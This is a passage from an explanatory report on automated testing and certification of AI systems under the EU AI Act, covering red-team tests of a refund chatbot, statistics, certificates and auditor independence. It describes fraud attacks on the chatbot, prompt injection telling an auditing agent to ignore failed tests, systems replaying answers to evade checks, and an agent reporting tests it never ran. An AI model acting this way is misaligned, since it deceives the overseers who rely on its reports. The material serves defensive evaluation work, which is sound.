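| Attacker | Ordinary customer account, file uploads, up to 100 chats per refund |
| Metric | Share of forbidden refunds that the attacker obtains at least once |
| Threshold | At most 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence |
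| Frequency | Weekly and before every new release |
| Evidence | All chats, payment records and software versions, kept for two years |

Next, a test generator creates the cases. It might create an order from 40 days ago, which the 30-day rule excludes, and write a message in which the customer claims that the manager has approved the refund. It can vary the reason the refund is forbidden, the wording of the attack and where the text appears, such as in the chat or an uploaded receipt. Because the generator also creates the order, testers know in advance that the correct outcome is no payment. This avoids the oracle problem, which makes the skin-lesion classifier so expensive to test.

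The generator can draw attacks from a fixed list or use a second language model that reads the assistant's replies and rewrites its message after each failure. The second method imitates a fraudster better, because fixed lists miss most attacks adapted to a particular defence. ETSI's working group on AI testing has AI-driven test generation among its tasks. The generator must also produce legitimate requests, because otherwise an assistant that refused every payment would get a perfect result.

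An interface then delivers the cases to the system. To test the whole system, it has to open chats and upload files as a customer's browser does, rather than send text straight to the language model. It also needs fictitious orders and a payment account that moves no real money. The vendor can provide a separate copy of the system, but someone has to confirm that its settings match those of the live one. If the live shop blocks any customer who opens 20 chats in an hour, the tester must decide whether to leave that protection on. The result applies to the shop's service if the protection is on, but if it is off, the result applies only to the assistant and will probably be worse.

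A rule or a judge decides the outcome of each case. A simple rule is enough for payments, where the assistant fails if the payment record contains a refund for the forbidden order. The program has to wait long enough for delayed payments to appear. It also needs a separate category for chats that crashed, because a crashed chat produces no refund and would otherwise count as a successful defence. A rule cannot easily decide whether the assistant promised a refund without paying it, so this takes a person or a language-model judge, whose error rates the tester has to measure. ETSI's method requires any assessment of measurement uncertainty to cover AI components in the test tools.

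If the assistant withstands the attacks in all of 299 randomly generated cases, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that these attacks would obtain fewer than 1 per cent of such refunds. The test takes up to 100 chats per case, or 29,900 in total. If each chat cost two cents, each weekly test would cost the vendor up to about €600.

However, requiring a perfect score every week would often fail an assistant that meets the requirement. Suppose the attacks obtain one forbidden refund in 1,000, so the assistant is ten times better than required. It would still fail about one weekly test in four. If the program withdrew the certificate after every failure, the shop would have to switch off a conforming assistant about 13 times a year. With 473 cases and one failure allowed, the tester would keep the same 95 per cent confidence, and the assistant would pass about 92 per cent of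 the weekly tests. The vendor should still investigate a single failure, since a fraudster who found the same trick would use it repeatedly.

Weekly testing also gives a bad assistant 52 chances a year to pass by luck, so a vendor must not be able to base the certificate on the assistant's best week.

Finally, the program stores the full chat, the order, the payment record and the version of every component, including the test software, because an assessor who disputes a failure needs them. Repeating the same messages may not reproduce the failure, since the assistant's wording is partly random, but the payment record proves that it occurred.

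### What a program can learn from logs

TS 104 008 contains a worked example that resembles the refund assistant. A fictional company uses a program to summarise customers' support tickets and draft replies, and wants to keep names, email addresses and phone numbers out of the program's outputs and logs. The requirement allows detected personal data in at most 0.5 per cent of outputs and log entries. Every week and after each deployment, software searches for names with a language-processing model and for email addresses and phone numbers with fixed patterns. The sample report records a rate of 0.3 per cent and a pass.

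This test examines logs and a sample of outputs without attacking the system, so it can find leaks in ordinary use but may miss one that only an unusual message would cause. The report doesn't give the sample size. If the 0.3 per cent came from three detections in 1,000 outputs, a system with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would produce three or fewer detections about one time in four. Thirty detections in 10,000 outputs would be strong evidence that the rate is below the limit. ETSI's own criteria recommend documenting such variability, for instance with confidence intervals.

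The company chose 0.5 per cent instead of zero partly because the software sometimes mistakes harmless text for personal data. This makes the threshold hard to interpret, because an allowance meant for false alarms also permits real leaks. People could instead review the 30 flagged outputs and count only the real leaks. They would also have to search some unflagged outputs, since software that finds only 60 per cent of leaks would report 0.3 per cent when the true rate was 0.5 per cent. The requirement calls for weekly checks, but the sample report gives a single figure of 0.3 per cent for all of July, which could be the average of one week at 1.2 per cent and three at zero.

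Logs are more useful for checking refunds. A program can check every payment against the order date, the amount and the policy, and find every forbidden refund these records reveal, whether an attack or an ordinary mistake caused it. If the payment code is meant to refuse such refunds itself, the log also shows whether it does.

Logs are less useful for the skin-lesion classifier, because a correct diagnosis may arrive months after the photograph. A program can at least check whether the photographs have changed. Another of ETSI's examples, a system that forecasts demand for a retailer, uses the Population Stability Index for this. If pᵢ is the share of the training data in category i and qᵢ is its share of the data in use, the usual formula is

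> PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

In ETSI's example, the limit is 0.20. The program measures 0.27, declares the system temporarily non-conformant and sets a date for retraining. Suppose instead that dark skin appears in 20 per cent of the classifier's training photographs and 40 per cent of its users' photographs. The index is 0.196, so the classifier would pass, although the share of dark skin has doubled. If it performs much worse on dark skin, it may miss many more melanomas while the index stays below the limit. The index can also exceed the limit when accuracy has not changed. It therefore cannot replace measuring the classifier's performance, and a high value is a reason to collect diagnoses and take that measurement.

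### A pipeline that tests every change

The certification scheme by Forster and colleagues, from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the certification company CertX, shows how much of a whole assessment a program can take over. They analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and derived objectives from them. Each objective has one or more means of compliance, which can be a process, a document or a technical method. The current version has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance:

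| Area | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

Under one objective, the applicant must choose suitable performance metrics for each main task, justify the choice, and state the performance it expects on the training, validation and test data. A program can check that the applicant has defined metrics and that the system reaches the stated figures. Someone who knows how the system will be used has to judge the justification, because a program would accept overall accuracy as the metric for a melanoma detector even though sensitivity is more suitable.

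For the technical part, the team evaluated 95 methods for examining AI models and selected 50 for practical testing, based on their relevance, their running time, and the computing power and information they need. Many come from public toolboxes, such as IBM's ART for attacks and UQ360 for uncertainty. Forster and colleagues note that the developers of such toolboxes mostly worked without considering certification, so it is not entirely clear how suitable the tools are for assessing compliance. Automation lets the tester run an attack more often, but does not make a weak attack stronger.

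When a developer changes the model's source code or data, the pipeline automatically retrains the model, runs the tests, and stores the results with the versions of the code, data and parameters. Developers can use the pipeline to track compliance during development, and certification bodies can use it to test clients' models. The team tried the workflow on two computer-vision systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites.

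Automatic testing mainly helps the maker of our classifier by showing when a change meant to improve results on blurred pictures worsens results on dark skin, provided the tests cover both. But a maker who keeps adjusting the classifier until it passes will gradually fit it to the pipeline's test photographs, so the certification body needs photographs that the pipeline has never used.

The vendor of the refund assistant could have the opposite problem. The assistant's language model probably belongs to another company, which may update it without any change to the vendor's code or data. A pipeline that runs tests only when the code or data changes would not start a new test after such an update.

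Human oversight has more objectives than any other area of the scheme, and its tests seem the hardest to automate. The objectives include giving people ways to monitor and control the system and preserving their ability to decide for themselves. A program can check that the classifier's override button works, but it takes a trial with doctors to find out whether a busy doctor would notice a wrong score and press the button.

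### Re-examining a system that is already in use

A pipeline of this kind needs the developer's code and data. *Towards a Secure Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Elahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SFAIR, a tool that lets a regulator examine a system after its release. It works rather like professional licensing. The regulator examines the system before deployment and records a score for its "operational qualification", which covers how correctly, fairly, efficiently and robustly it works. SFAIR later repeats the examination automatically and compares the new score with the old one.

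Elahi and colleagues call this the temporal self-replacement test, because the system is compared with its earlier version instead of with people or rival products. The comparison is useful for detecting decline, but it does not show that the original was good enough, so the regulator still has to set a minimum score and decide which properties count. A single score can also hide an important change. If the score were a simple average, an increase in a classifier's speed could offset a drop in its accuracy on melanomas. The regulator should therefore look at each property separately.

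SFAIR is also designed to prevent cheating. For example, a system could replay stored answers from an earlier examination to hide a fault. SFAIR chooses test inputs and times at random, disguises the inputs, encrypts its communications and uses hardware protection in AMD processors. The researchers demonstrated a prototype on an open-source, high-risk AI system and published the code.

A laboratory testing the refund assistant would need similar precautions. If all its fictitious customers shared a postcode and had opened their accounts on the same day, the vendor could identify them and route their chats to a more cautious version of the assistant. Even if the vendor did not intend to cheat, fraud-detection software might flag the strange accounts, and the laboratory would then be measuring how the shop treats suspicious customers rather than ordinary ones.

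### What public test platforms decide

Several public platforms already run tests automatically, but most do not give a verdict on a product. COMPL-AI, which ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released in 2024, links benchmarks for language models to principles in the AI Act. Singapore's AI Verify, launched in 2022, combines software tests of predictive models with questions about the company's processes. Its sister project for language models, Moonshot, runs benchmarks and helps people attack an application. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how chatbots respond to requests involving hazards such as violent crime. NIST's programme of secret tests also belongs in this group.

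| Platform | What it produces | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| COMPL-AI | Scores for a model, grouped by legal principle | Which score is high enough, and whether the finished product complies |
| AI Verify | Test results on fairness, robustness and explainability, plus a process checklist | Whether the answers are true and the results acceptable |
| Moonshot | Benchmark results and records of attacks | Which tests to run and what the results imply |
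| AILuminate | A grade from "Poor" to "Excellent" | Whether that grade is good enough for a particular use |
| NIST's programme | Performance on secret datasets | Whether the performance is good enough for a product |

AILuminate comes closest to giving a verdict, because it converts the results into a grade using a published rule. The grade helps a buyer compare two chatbots, but a chatbot that refuses to help with violent crime may still pay refunds to fraudsters. Moonshot would be more useful to the shop, because testers can connect their own application and add their own prompts. They would still have to do most of the work themselves, including writing the forbidden refund cases, connecting the payment records and setting the 1 per cent limit.

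If the vendor buys its language model from a supplier, ETSI's method lets the vendor's test program query the supplier's assessment results automatically and include them in its own. ETSI describes this as a chain of assurance in which each company is responsible for its own contribution. The vendor gets results from tests that only the supplier can run. But the vendor still has to test the assembled system, because the supplier never tested the shop's refund policy or payment code, and a product built on a safe model can be unsafe if the vendor gives the model too many permissions.

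### Keeping the questions secret

A secret test set stops a vendor from training its product on the questions, but automated testing of a deployed system gradually reveals the questions, because the vendor's servers normally log every message the assistant receives. If a laboratory randomly draws 299 cases each week from a bank of 10,000 attack cases, the vendor will have received about 79 per cent of the bank after a year.

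The laboratory could forbid the vendor to keep the messages, but it would struggle to verify that the vendor had complied. It could run the assistant on its own computers, but the vendor may be unable to hand over a language model that somebody else owns. The most practical answer is probably to publish the procedure and keep generating new cases. If the generator varies its wording enough, a vendor who knows that the test will include false claims of a manager's approval can prepare only by making the assistant resist such claims in general. If the generator has only 50 sentence patterns, the vendor can prepare by learning those patterns instead.

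For AILuminate, MLCommons keeps the official prompts hidden and provides separate ones for practice, so vendors can find and fix weaknesses before the official test. A laboratory could do the same with attacks that seek forbidden refunds, and compare the results on the two sets. If an assistant resists 99 per cent of the practice attacks but only 80 per cent of the hidden ones, the vendor has probably fitted it to the practice set.

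### When the test software changes the score

The software that connects a model to a test is called a harness. It presents the tasks, passes on the model's actions and records the results. Suppose a laboratory tests a model on the same long tasks with two harnesses. The first shows the model only the latest steps, while the second also supplies a summary of everything it has done so far. The model might complete 60 per cent of the tasks with the first and 90 per cent with the second.

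Both figures can be correct, because they describe different things. A buyer comparing models needs a harness that treats them all the same. A product certificate should be based on a test of the product as customers use it, including any software the vendor has built around the model. If the vendor supplies a special harness that customers do not get, the score does not describe the product they can buy.

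In security tests, a poor harness can make a product look better than it is. If it cannot upload files, it will never deliver an attack hidden in a receipt, and if it cuts off long conversations, it may miss an attack that takes 30 messages. A laboratory can check for such faults by first testing two deliberately bad assistants. An assistant that pays every request should fail all the forbidden cases, including those with attachments, and an assistant that never pays should fail all the legitimate ones. If the harness reports anything else, the laboratory has to repair it before testing the real product.

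The test report should therefore name the harness and the product, with the version of each. If the assistant's result gets worse after the laboratory improves the harness, the laboratory can run the old version again to find out whether the assistant or the new harness caused the drop.

### Who checks an automated auditor?

In ETSI's method, the company under assessment chooses the metrics, builds the measuring system and oversees the measurements. An outside assessor can review these choices and the results. ETSI also describes a "living certificate". The certification body's software continuously reads the provider's evidence and may renew or revoke the certificate automatically. The provider is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body is liable for applying the decision rules correctly.

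This division of labour is efficient, but the program checks only what the provider sends, so it cannot detect what is missing. If a faulty setting kept the refund assistant's night-time chats out of the log, the program could renew the certificate every morning without checking any of them. The certification body should therefore send some test messages of its own at unannounced times and check that they appear in the evidence.

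An AI agent could take over more of the assessor's work by reading the vendor's documents, comparing them with the requirements, running tests and drafting findings. The inspection and certification company Bureau Veritas had begun to bring AI agents into audits by April 2026. If a vendor has 10,000 incident records, an agent can read them all, while a person might have time for 200. But the agent can also overlook a contradiction or report a test it never ran, and either error is hard to notice in a fluent report.

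The audited company writes much of what the auditing agent reads, which exposes the agent to prompt injection. For example, a technical document might contain a hidden instruction to ignore failed tests. The certification body can limit the damage by not letting the agent issue certificates and by having ordinary software, rather than the agent, calculate the pass or fail results.

The body can plant known faults in sample files to measure how many the agent misses. If the agent finds 57 of 60, its observed detection rate is 95 per cent, but with so few faults the body can only be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is above about 88 per cent. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones, including omissions, which are harder to spot than false statements.

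People should audit some cases from the beginning without seeing the agent's report. A reviewer who only reads the report can check its findings but will rarely discover a fault it doesn't mention. A second AI agent can help by looking for disagreements, though two agents built on the same language model may well miss the same things. If people find a serious fault the agent overlooked, the certification body has to re-examine the other products the agent passed, which it can do only if it has kept the evidence.

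## What existing AI certificates attest

Certification bodies already offer several AI certificates, so the maker of the skin-lesion classifier and the vendor of the refund assistant don't have to wait for the AI Act's missing standards. The certificates cover different things, however, and a clinic that sees the word "certified" may assume that a laboratory tested the classifier when an auditor only looked at how the company manages its work.

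### From the company to the agent

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews that govern its AI work. LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, certifies the process by which a company designs, evaluates and maintains AI. TÜV Austria's Trusted AI scheme certifies a particular machine-learning system. AIUC-1 is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, such as a refund assistant. The company is a start-up that links certification to insurance.

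| Certificate | Object | Evidence examined | Does the assessment include tests of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Policies, risk assessments, records and interviews | No |
| LNE | A development process | Procedures and records for design, evaluation and maintenance | No, but the company must show how it evaluates its own models |
| TÜV Austria Trusted AI | One machine-learning system | Software development, data, ethics and privacy, monitoring, and statistical tests on independent samples | Yes |
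| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | The company's safeguards and the results of attacks on the agent | Yes |

TÜV Austria's certificate rests partly on evidence about the development process. Schweighofer and colleagues explain that its auditors also examine the team's competence and how it gathered its data.

A management system certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts one year and requires new tests of the agent every quarter. A shorter period makes sense for an agent because a vendor can replace the agent's language model overnight, while a company's procedures usually change more slowly.

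### A certified company with a fragile classifier

Suppose the maker of the skin-lesion classifier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A laboratory then adds mild noise to its test photographs, about as much as a phone camera produces in a dim room, and the classifier flags 70 per cent of melanomas, down from 96 per cent. The certification body may still have done its job properly.

The auditor checked whether the company assesses the risks of its AI systems, evaluates their performance and corrects problems. The company may have a procedure for testing with noisy photographs, with a minimum score of 65 per cent that it chose itself. If it ran the test, recorded 70 per cent and filed the report, it followed its procedure. It may also have considered the result poor, warned doctors to use good lighting and documented its decision to accept the remaining risk. Or the auditor, who can read only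 a sample of the records, may have picked records for another product.

The two facts would conflict if the company's own procedure required a noise test that nobody ran, or if clinics had reported missed melanomas and nobody had investigated. An auditor who found either failure should record a nonconformity, meaning an unmet requirement of the standard. A clinic that discovers the weakness can therefore ask the maker for its record of the problem and of how it responded. Without a management system, the maker might have no such record and nobody responsible for answering.

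Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, try to make such an audit more informative. They split the standard into 159 questions and keep the auditor's verdict on each, but add a second grade for the practice's maturity. This grade is based on how well the company documents, carries out, monitors and improves the practice, and coordinates it across the system. The required grade rises with the harm a failure could cause.

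The researchers tried this on a fictional operator of autonomous vehicles, using made-up records. It conformed on 89.9 per cent of the questions, but only 34.3 per cent of the conforming answers reached the method's "High-assurance" category. With other definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 per cent. The figures show that an operator can meet nearly every requirement and still have practices too weak for the risks involved. Because the case is fictional, they don't show how mature certified companies are. Even the second grade concerns the company's practices, and Surve and colleagues say it does not replace technical security tests.

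Certification bodies sometimes describe the standard in ways that a customer could easily mistake for a judgement on the AI systems themselves. According to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, certification by BSI, the British standards and certification organisation, lets companies demonstrate that their AI systems are "developed and managed responsibly, transparently and ethically".

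Companies can get the two kinds of assessment separately. Corsight, which makes facial-recognition software, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and also had BSI assess its product. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* reports that the product assessment included tests on controlled datasets and checks for bias and for resilience to degraded data. This assessment comes much closer than the certificate to answering the clinic's question about noise, but a buyer would still need to know how degraded the data were and what score counted as good enough.

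### Which systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act has two procedures of its own for showing that a high-risk AI system conforms. Under Annex VI (internal control), the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, and confirms that it developed and monitors the AI system as documented. No notified body takes part, as VDE, the German electrical engineering association, notes. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality management system, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*.

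The procedure depends on what the system is for. The dates in this table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026 to include the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that postponed them.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider, under Annex VI | 2 December 2027 |
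| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body under Annex VII, or the provider if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can thus declare conformity itself, even if the software affects thousands of people. The refund assistant isn't high-risk, so neither procedure applies to it.

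Providers of biometric systems cannot yet use the self-assessment option because the harmonised standards for the Act's technical requirements are not ready. Unless the Commission issues common specifications as a substitute, these providers need a notified body.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which contains the Omnibus, sets a similar condition for regulated products. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If such a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can assess it only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems.

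Medical-device law would normally require a notified body to assess the skin-lesion classifier anyway. That body would check the AI Act's requirements, including accuracy and robustness, in the same assessment. For machinery, by contrast, the Omnibus moved the AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them, according to a legal update on Mondaq.

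The assessor differs in two exceptional cases. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns the assessment to a market surveillance authority instead of a notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions intend to use a biometric system that needs an Annex VII assessment. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for outside assessments of some systems that a model developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems integrated into very large online platforms. It delegates this work to notified bodies, which the provider pays.

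A notified body doesn't necessarily test the product. In a webinar on the Act, BSI (2026) explained that the assessor can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. An assessor who is satisfied can therefore approve the skin-lesion classifier without running it on any photographs. The document issued under Annex VII is called a Union technical documentation assessment certificate, and the technical documentation is what the assessor must examine in every case.

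### Accreditation is not designation

A member state must designate a body before it can issue that certificate. The Commission lists designated bodies in the NANDO database, where providers can check whether a body may assess systems under the AI Act, and which kinds.

Two large certification companies have been accredited to assess biometric AI systems. In March 2026, DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess systems for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Six days later, BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for biometric systems. Accreditation alone doesn't authorise a body to issue the regulatory certificate. DEKRA nevertheless described itself in its press release as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" and urged manufacturers to seek certification early.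 By mid-October, neither company had announced its designation, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

Medical devices face a similar delay. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that designation procedures under the AI Act might not start until early 2027. Notified bodies would then have less than two years to obtain designation and assess all the devices before August 2028.

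The Omnibus, adopted in July, eases this problem. It temporarily allows existing notified bodies for medical devices and certain other products to assess the AI requirements too, provided that the authorities have already checked them against the AI Act's main rules on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the law's preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would run out about six months before the duties for the skin-lesion classifier begin. A maker planning an assessment in the summer of 2028 should ask its notified body now whether it intends to apply.

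### What a cybersecurity certificate covers

Article 42 of the AI Act lets providers reuse some evidence produced under cybersecurity law. If a high-risk system has a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme listed in the Official Journal of the European Union, authorities presume that it meets the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements that the certificate covers. The Omnibus added a reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. According to the Official Journal, a high-risk system that meets that law's security requirements also counts as meeting the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements that its declaration of conformity covers.

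The qualification matters for adversarial robustness because Article 15 treats inputs designed to fool a model as a cybersecurity problem. A declaration might show that an app encrypts its photographs and installs updates safely without showing that it resists altered pixels. The provider then has to supply separate evidence of that resistance. Neither shortcut shows that the system is accurate or copes with ordinary noise and blur. The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes medical devices, so the maker of the skin-lesion classifier cannot use that shortcut.

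### BSI's three schemes

Biometric Update describes three assessments that BSI launched on 14 October 2026. One, for high-risk biometric systems, follows Annex VII and reviews the technical documentation, the quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. Until a member state designates BSI, this service is a pilot that helps providers prepare, and BSI cannot issue the regulatory certificate. Passing the pilot may save a provider time later, but the provider must still go through the formal assessment.

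In another scheme, BSI tests applications built on language models, such as chatbots and summarisation tools. It tests the finished application, including the customer's data, instructions and safeguards, which is the right thing to test for the refund assistant. The tests can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language. The vendor gets an independent report on the results, strengths and areas for improvement. None of these measures covers whether a fraudster can obtain a forbidden refund, so the shop would have to commission that test separately.

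The remaining scheme examines how well a company manages the risks of one product. It uses NIST's risk-management framework and ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk. Companies that pass get a technical report, a certificate and the right to use the BSI Mark of Trust.

A vendor whose assistant did well in the performance tests has a report, while a vendor that manages its risks well has a certificate and a mark. A shop choosing between them could easily misread this, because it will notice the mark first. The report contains more of what the shop needs to know about the assistant's answers. The second vendor may also have tested its product thoroughly as part of managing its risks, so the shop should ask for the technical report behind the certificate.

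### An emotion recogniser assessed by its developers

The January 2026 paper *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* shows what a structured assessment can find when the assessors run the model. The researchers assessed a program for an art installation that uses a webcam to detect viewers' emotions from their faces and changes a film in response. The original software was no longer maintained, so they first rebuilt its neural network, which classifies facial expressions as anger, fear, calm or surprise. They then assessed it for reliability and fairness with the Fraunhofer catalogue, improved it and assessed it again.

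The available documentation recorded the original network's accuracy, and the rebuilt version was right 53.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers ran the model, they found that it gave its answers a probability of only about 27 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent that an even spread over the four emotions would give. The data also contained no information about age, gender or race, so nobody could have checked whether the system worked equally well for different groups.

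They added a third collection of faces, used software to estimate each person's age group, gender and race, and trained a much larger network. Its results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy overall (minimum: 60%) | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for women and men | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Largest gap between racial groups | 7.9 points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | 45.6% |
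| Accuracy on blurred pictures | 54.9% |

The researchers concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. That conclusion depends heavily on applying the 60 per cent minimum only to the overall figure, because the results for older people and for blurred pictures fall below it. The researchers accepted the low result for older people because they found no more training data for that age group and older people were not the installation's main audience. They accepted the low result for blurred pictures because the operator can keep the camera in focus. These reasons are plausible for an art installation, and the researchers note that other uses would first require a solution for older people.

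The rise in confidence is also less reassuring than it looks. The old network was right about twice as often as its confidence suggested, but the new one is overconfident by about 10 points if the 78.7 per cent is an average over all the test pictures. The old and new accuracy figures come from different sets of pictures, so part of the improvement in accuracy may be due to easier test data.

The assessment has no legal effect. Annex III lists emotion recognition under biometrics, so without harmonised standards the provider needs a notified body, but here the developers assessed their own system. The Fraunhofer catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor one of the Act's procedures. The provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the product after its release. Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in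 workplaces and schools except for medical or safety purposes, so no assessment could make other uses legal there.

### Certifying the process or the product

An auditor who read only the emotion recogniser's documentation would have missed the network's low confidence, which is a good reason to examine products themselves.

But product certification is expensive to maintain. If the maker of the skin-lesion classifier releases six updates a year, a laboratory may need hundreds of new melanoma cases to test each one properly. An audit of the maker's process covers all six updates, but it only checks that the maker tests them. It can also reveal problems that no test of the model would, such as complaints that never reach the engineers.

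An accident in October 2023 involved both kinds of failure. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. Surve and colleagues, who reconstruct the case from public investigations, report that the vehicle lost track of the pedestrian's position, chose an unsafe response, and finished the manoeuvre before remote staff could intervene. Investigators also criticised how the company communicated and reported the incident. A product test that covered this unusual situation might have exposed the unsafe manoeuvre, but finding the weaknesses in reporting would have required examining the organisation.

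Product certification also has too few accepted test methods. The inspection company TÜV SÜD and the testing company QuantPi announced a partnership in October 2026 to address this. In lifePR's *TÜV SÜD and QuantPi are joining forces to ensure AI safety*, they argue that few established procedures produce AI test results with the statistical validity and traceability that conformity assessment needs. Both companies sell services to fill this gap, but the slow progress of the EU's standards for accuracy and robustness supports their point.

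Data on whether certified systems work better would make it easier to choose between the two. The study by Surve and colleagues provides none, because its vehicle operator is invented. The emotion recogniser improved during its assessment, but it is only one system, and researchers rebuilt it to see whether it could pass. BSI cites a survey in which 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. This is evidence of demand for certificates, but it doesn't show that certified products are better.

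A useful study would run the same secret tests on certified and uncertified products of the same type. If 30 per cent of uncertified products and 20 per cent of certified ones failed, the researchers would need about 290 products in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Well-run companies are probably more likely to seek certification, and the researchers would have to allow for that too. Following companies before and after certification would help, especially if the researchers compared them with similar companies that were certified later.

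Until such data exist for the type of product it wants to buy, the clinic should give more weight to a test of the version it will use, on patients like its own. A certificate for the maker's process matters more after the purchase, when the clinic depends on the maker to test each update and respond to reports of missed melanomas. If the maker has only the process certificate, the clinic can ask for the test results that the process should have produced.

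## Who the assessor is: independence, access and competence

Suppose the maker of the skin-lesion classifier gives the clinic test results in which the classifier flagged 96 per cent of melanomas. The clinic would probably trust the figure less if the maker's own engineers had run the test. The argument for using a third party instead has four premises:

- The developer benefits when its product passes, so it has a conflict of interest.
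- An outside assessor does not have this conflict.
- The outside assessor can see enough of the product to find its faults.
- The outside assessor is competent to judge what it sees.

Developers who assess their own systems have a conflict of interest. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who headed Humane Intelligence, on the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". This matters even when developers are honest. Croce and Hein attacked 49 image classifiers and found 48 of them less robust than their developers had reported.

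The conflict is weaker when failures also cost the developer money. The shop will notice within weeks if the refund assistant pays fraudsters, and it can cancel the contract. But if the classifier misses a melanoma, the patient may find out years later and never connect it with the app, so the case for an outside test is stronger for the classifier.

### Who pays the assessor

The developer usually chooses and pays the outside assessor, so the assessor may benefit when the product passes. Suppose a laboratory charges the developer €50,000 for a test and would earn another €300,000 if the developer remained a client. If failing the product lowers the chance of keeping the client from 90 to 50 per cent, it costs the laboratory €120,000 on average, more than twice the test fee. New laws in Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, but the laboratory would still face this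 loss because it comes from future work, not the test fee.

Assessors vary in how much they depend on their clients. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many are small and therefore vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. Others can risk displeasing a developer. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety group Redwood writes that losing its official relationships with developers would not threaten the group's existence.

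Financial auditors have had this problem for much longer. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors of listed American companies from selling them many kinds of consulting. It also limited how long one partner can lead an audit and created a public body to inspect audit firms, but the audited company still pays the auditor.

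A laboratory that advised an AI maker on how to train its classifier for blurred photographs would later be judging the results of its own advice. Article 31 of the AI Act therefore bars notified bodies from consultancy that might conflict with their independence. A laboratory can still explain why a product failed, but it should leave the repair to others.

Makers of medical devices also choose and pay their notified body. EU law makes it harder to shop for a lenient one, because a manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals. But independence alone is not enough, as a breast implant scandal showed. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with industrial silicone and hid this from its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, which had audited its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. An auditor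 with no financial ties to the company could also have missed the fraud if shown only the same records. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

Pollution audits provide good evidence that the way auditors are hired matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show which mattered most. Checking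 the auditors was easier than it would be in AI, since a second team could measure the same chimney.

An AI certification scheme could copy all three changes and fund them with a levy on providers. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office and the member states to support assessors through competitions, grants and funding. Public money would make assessors less dependent on developers but more dependent on governments, which may want a domestic company to succeed.

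### How much the assessor can see

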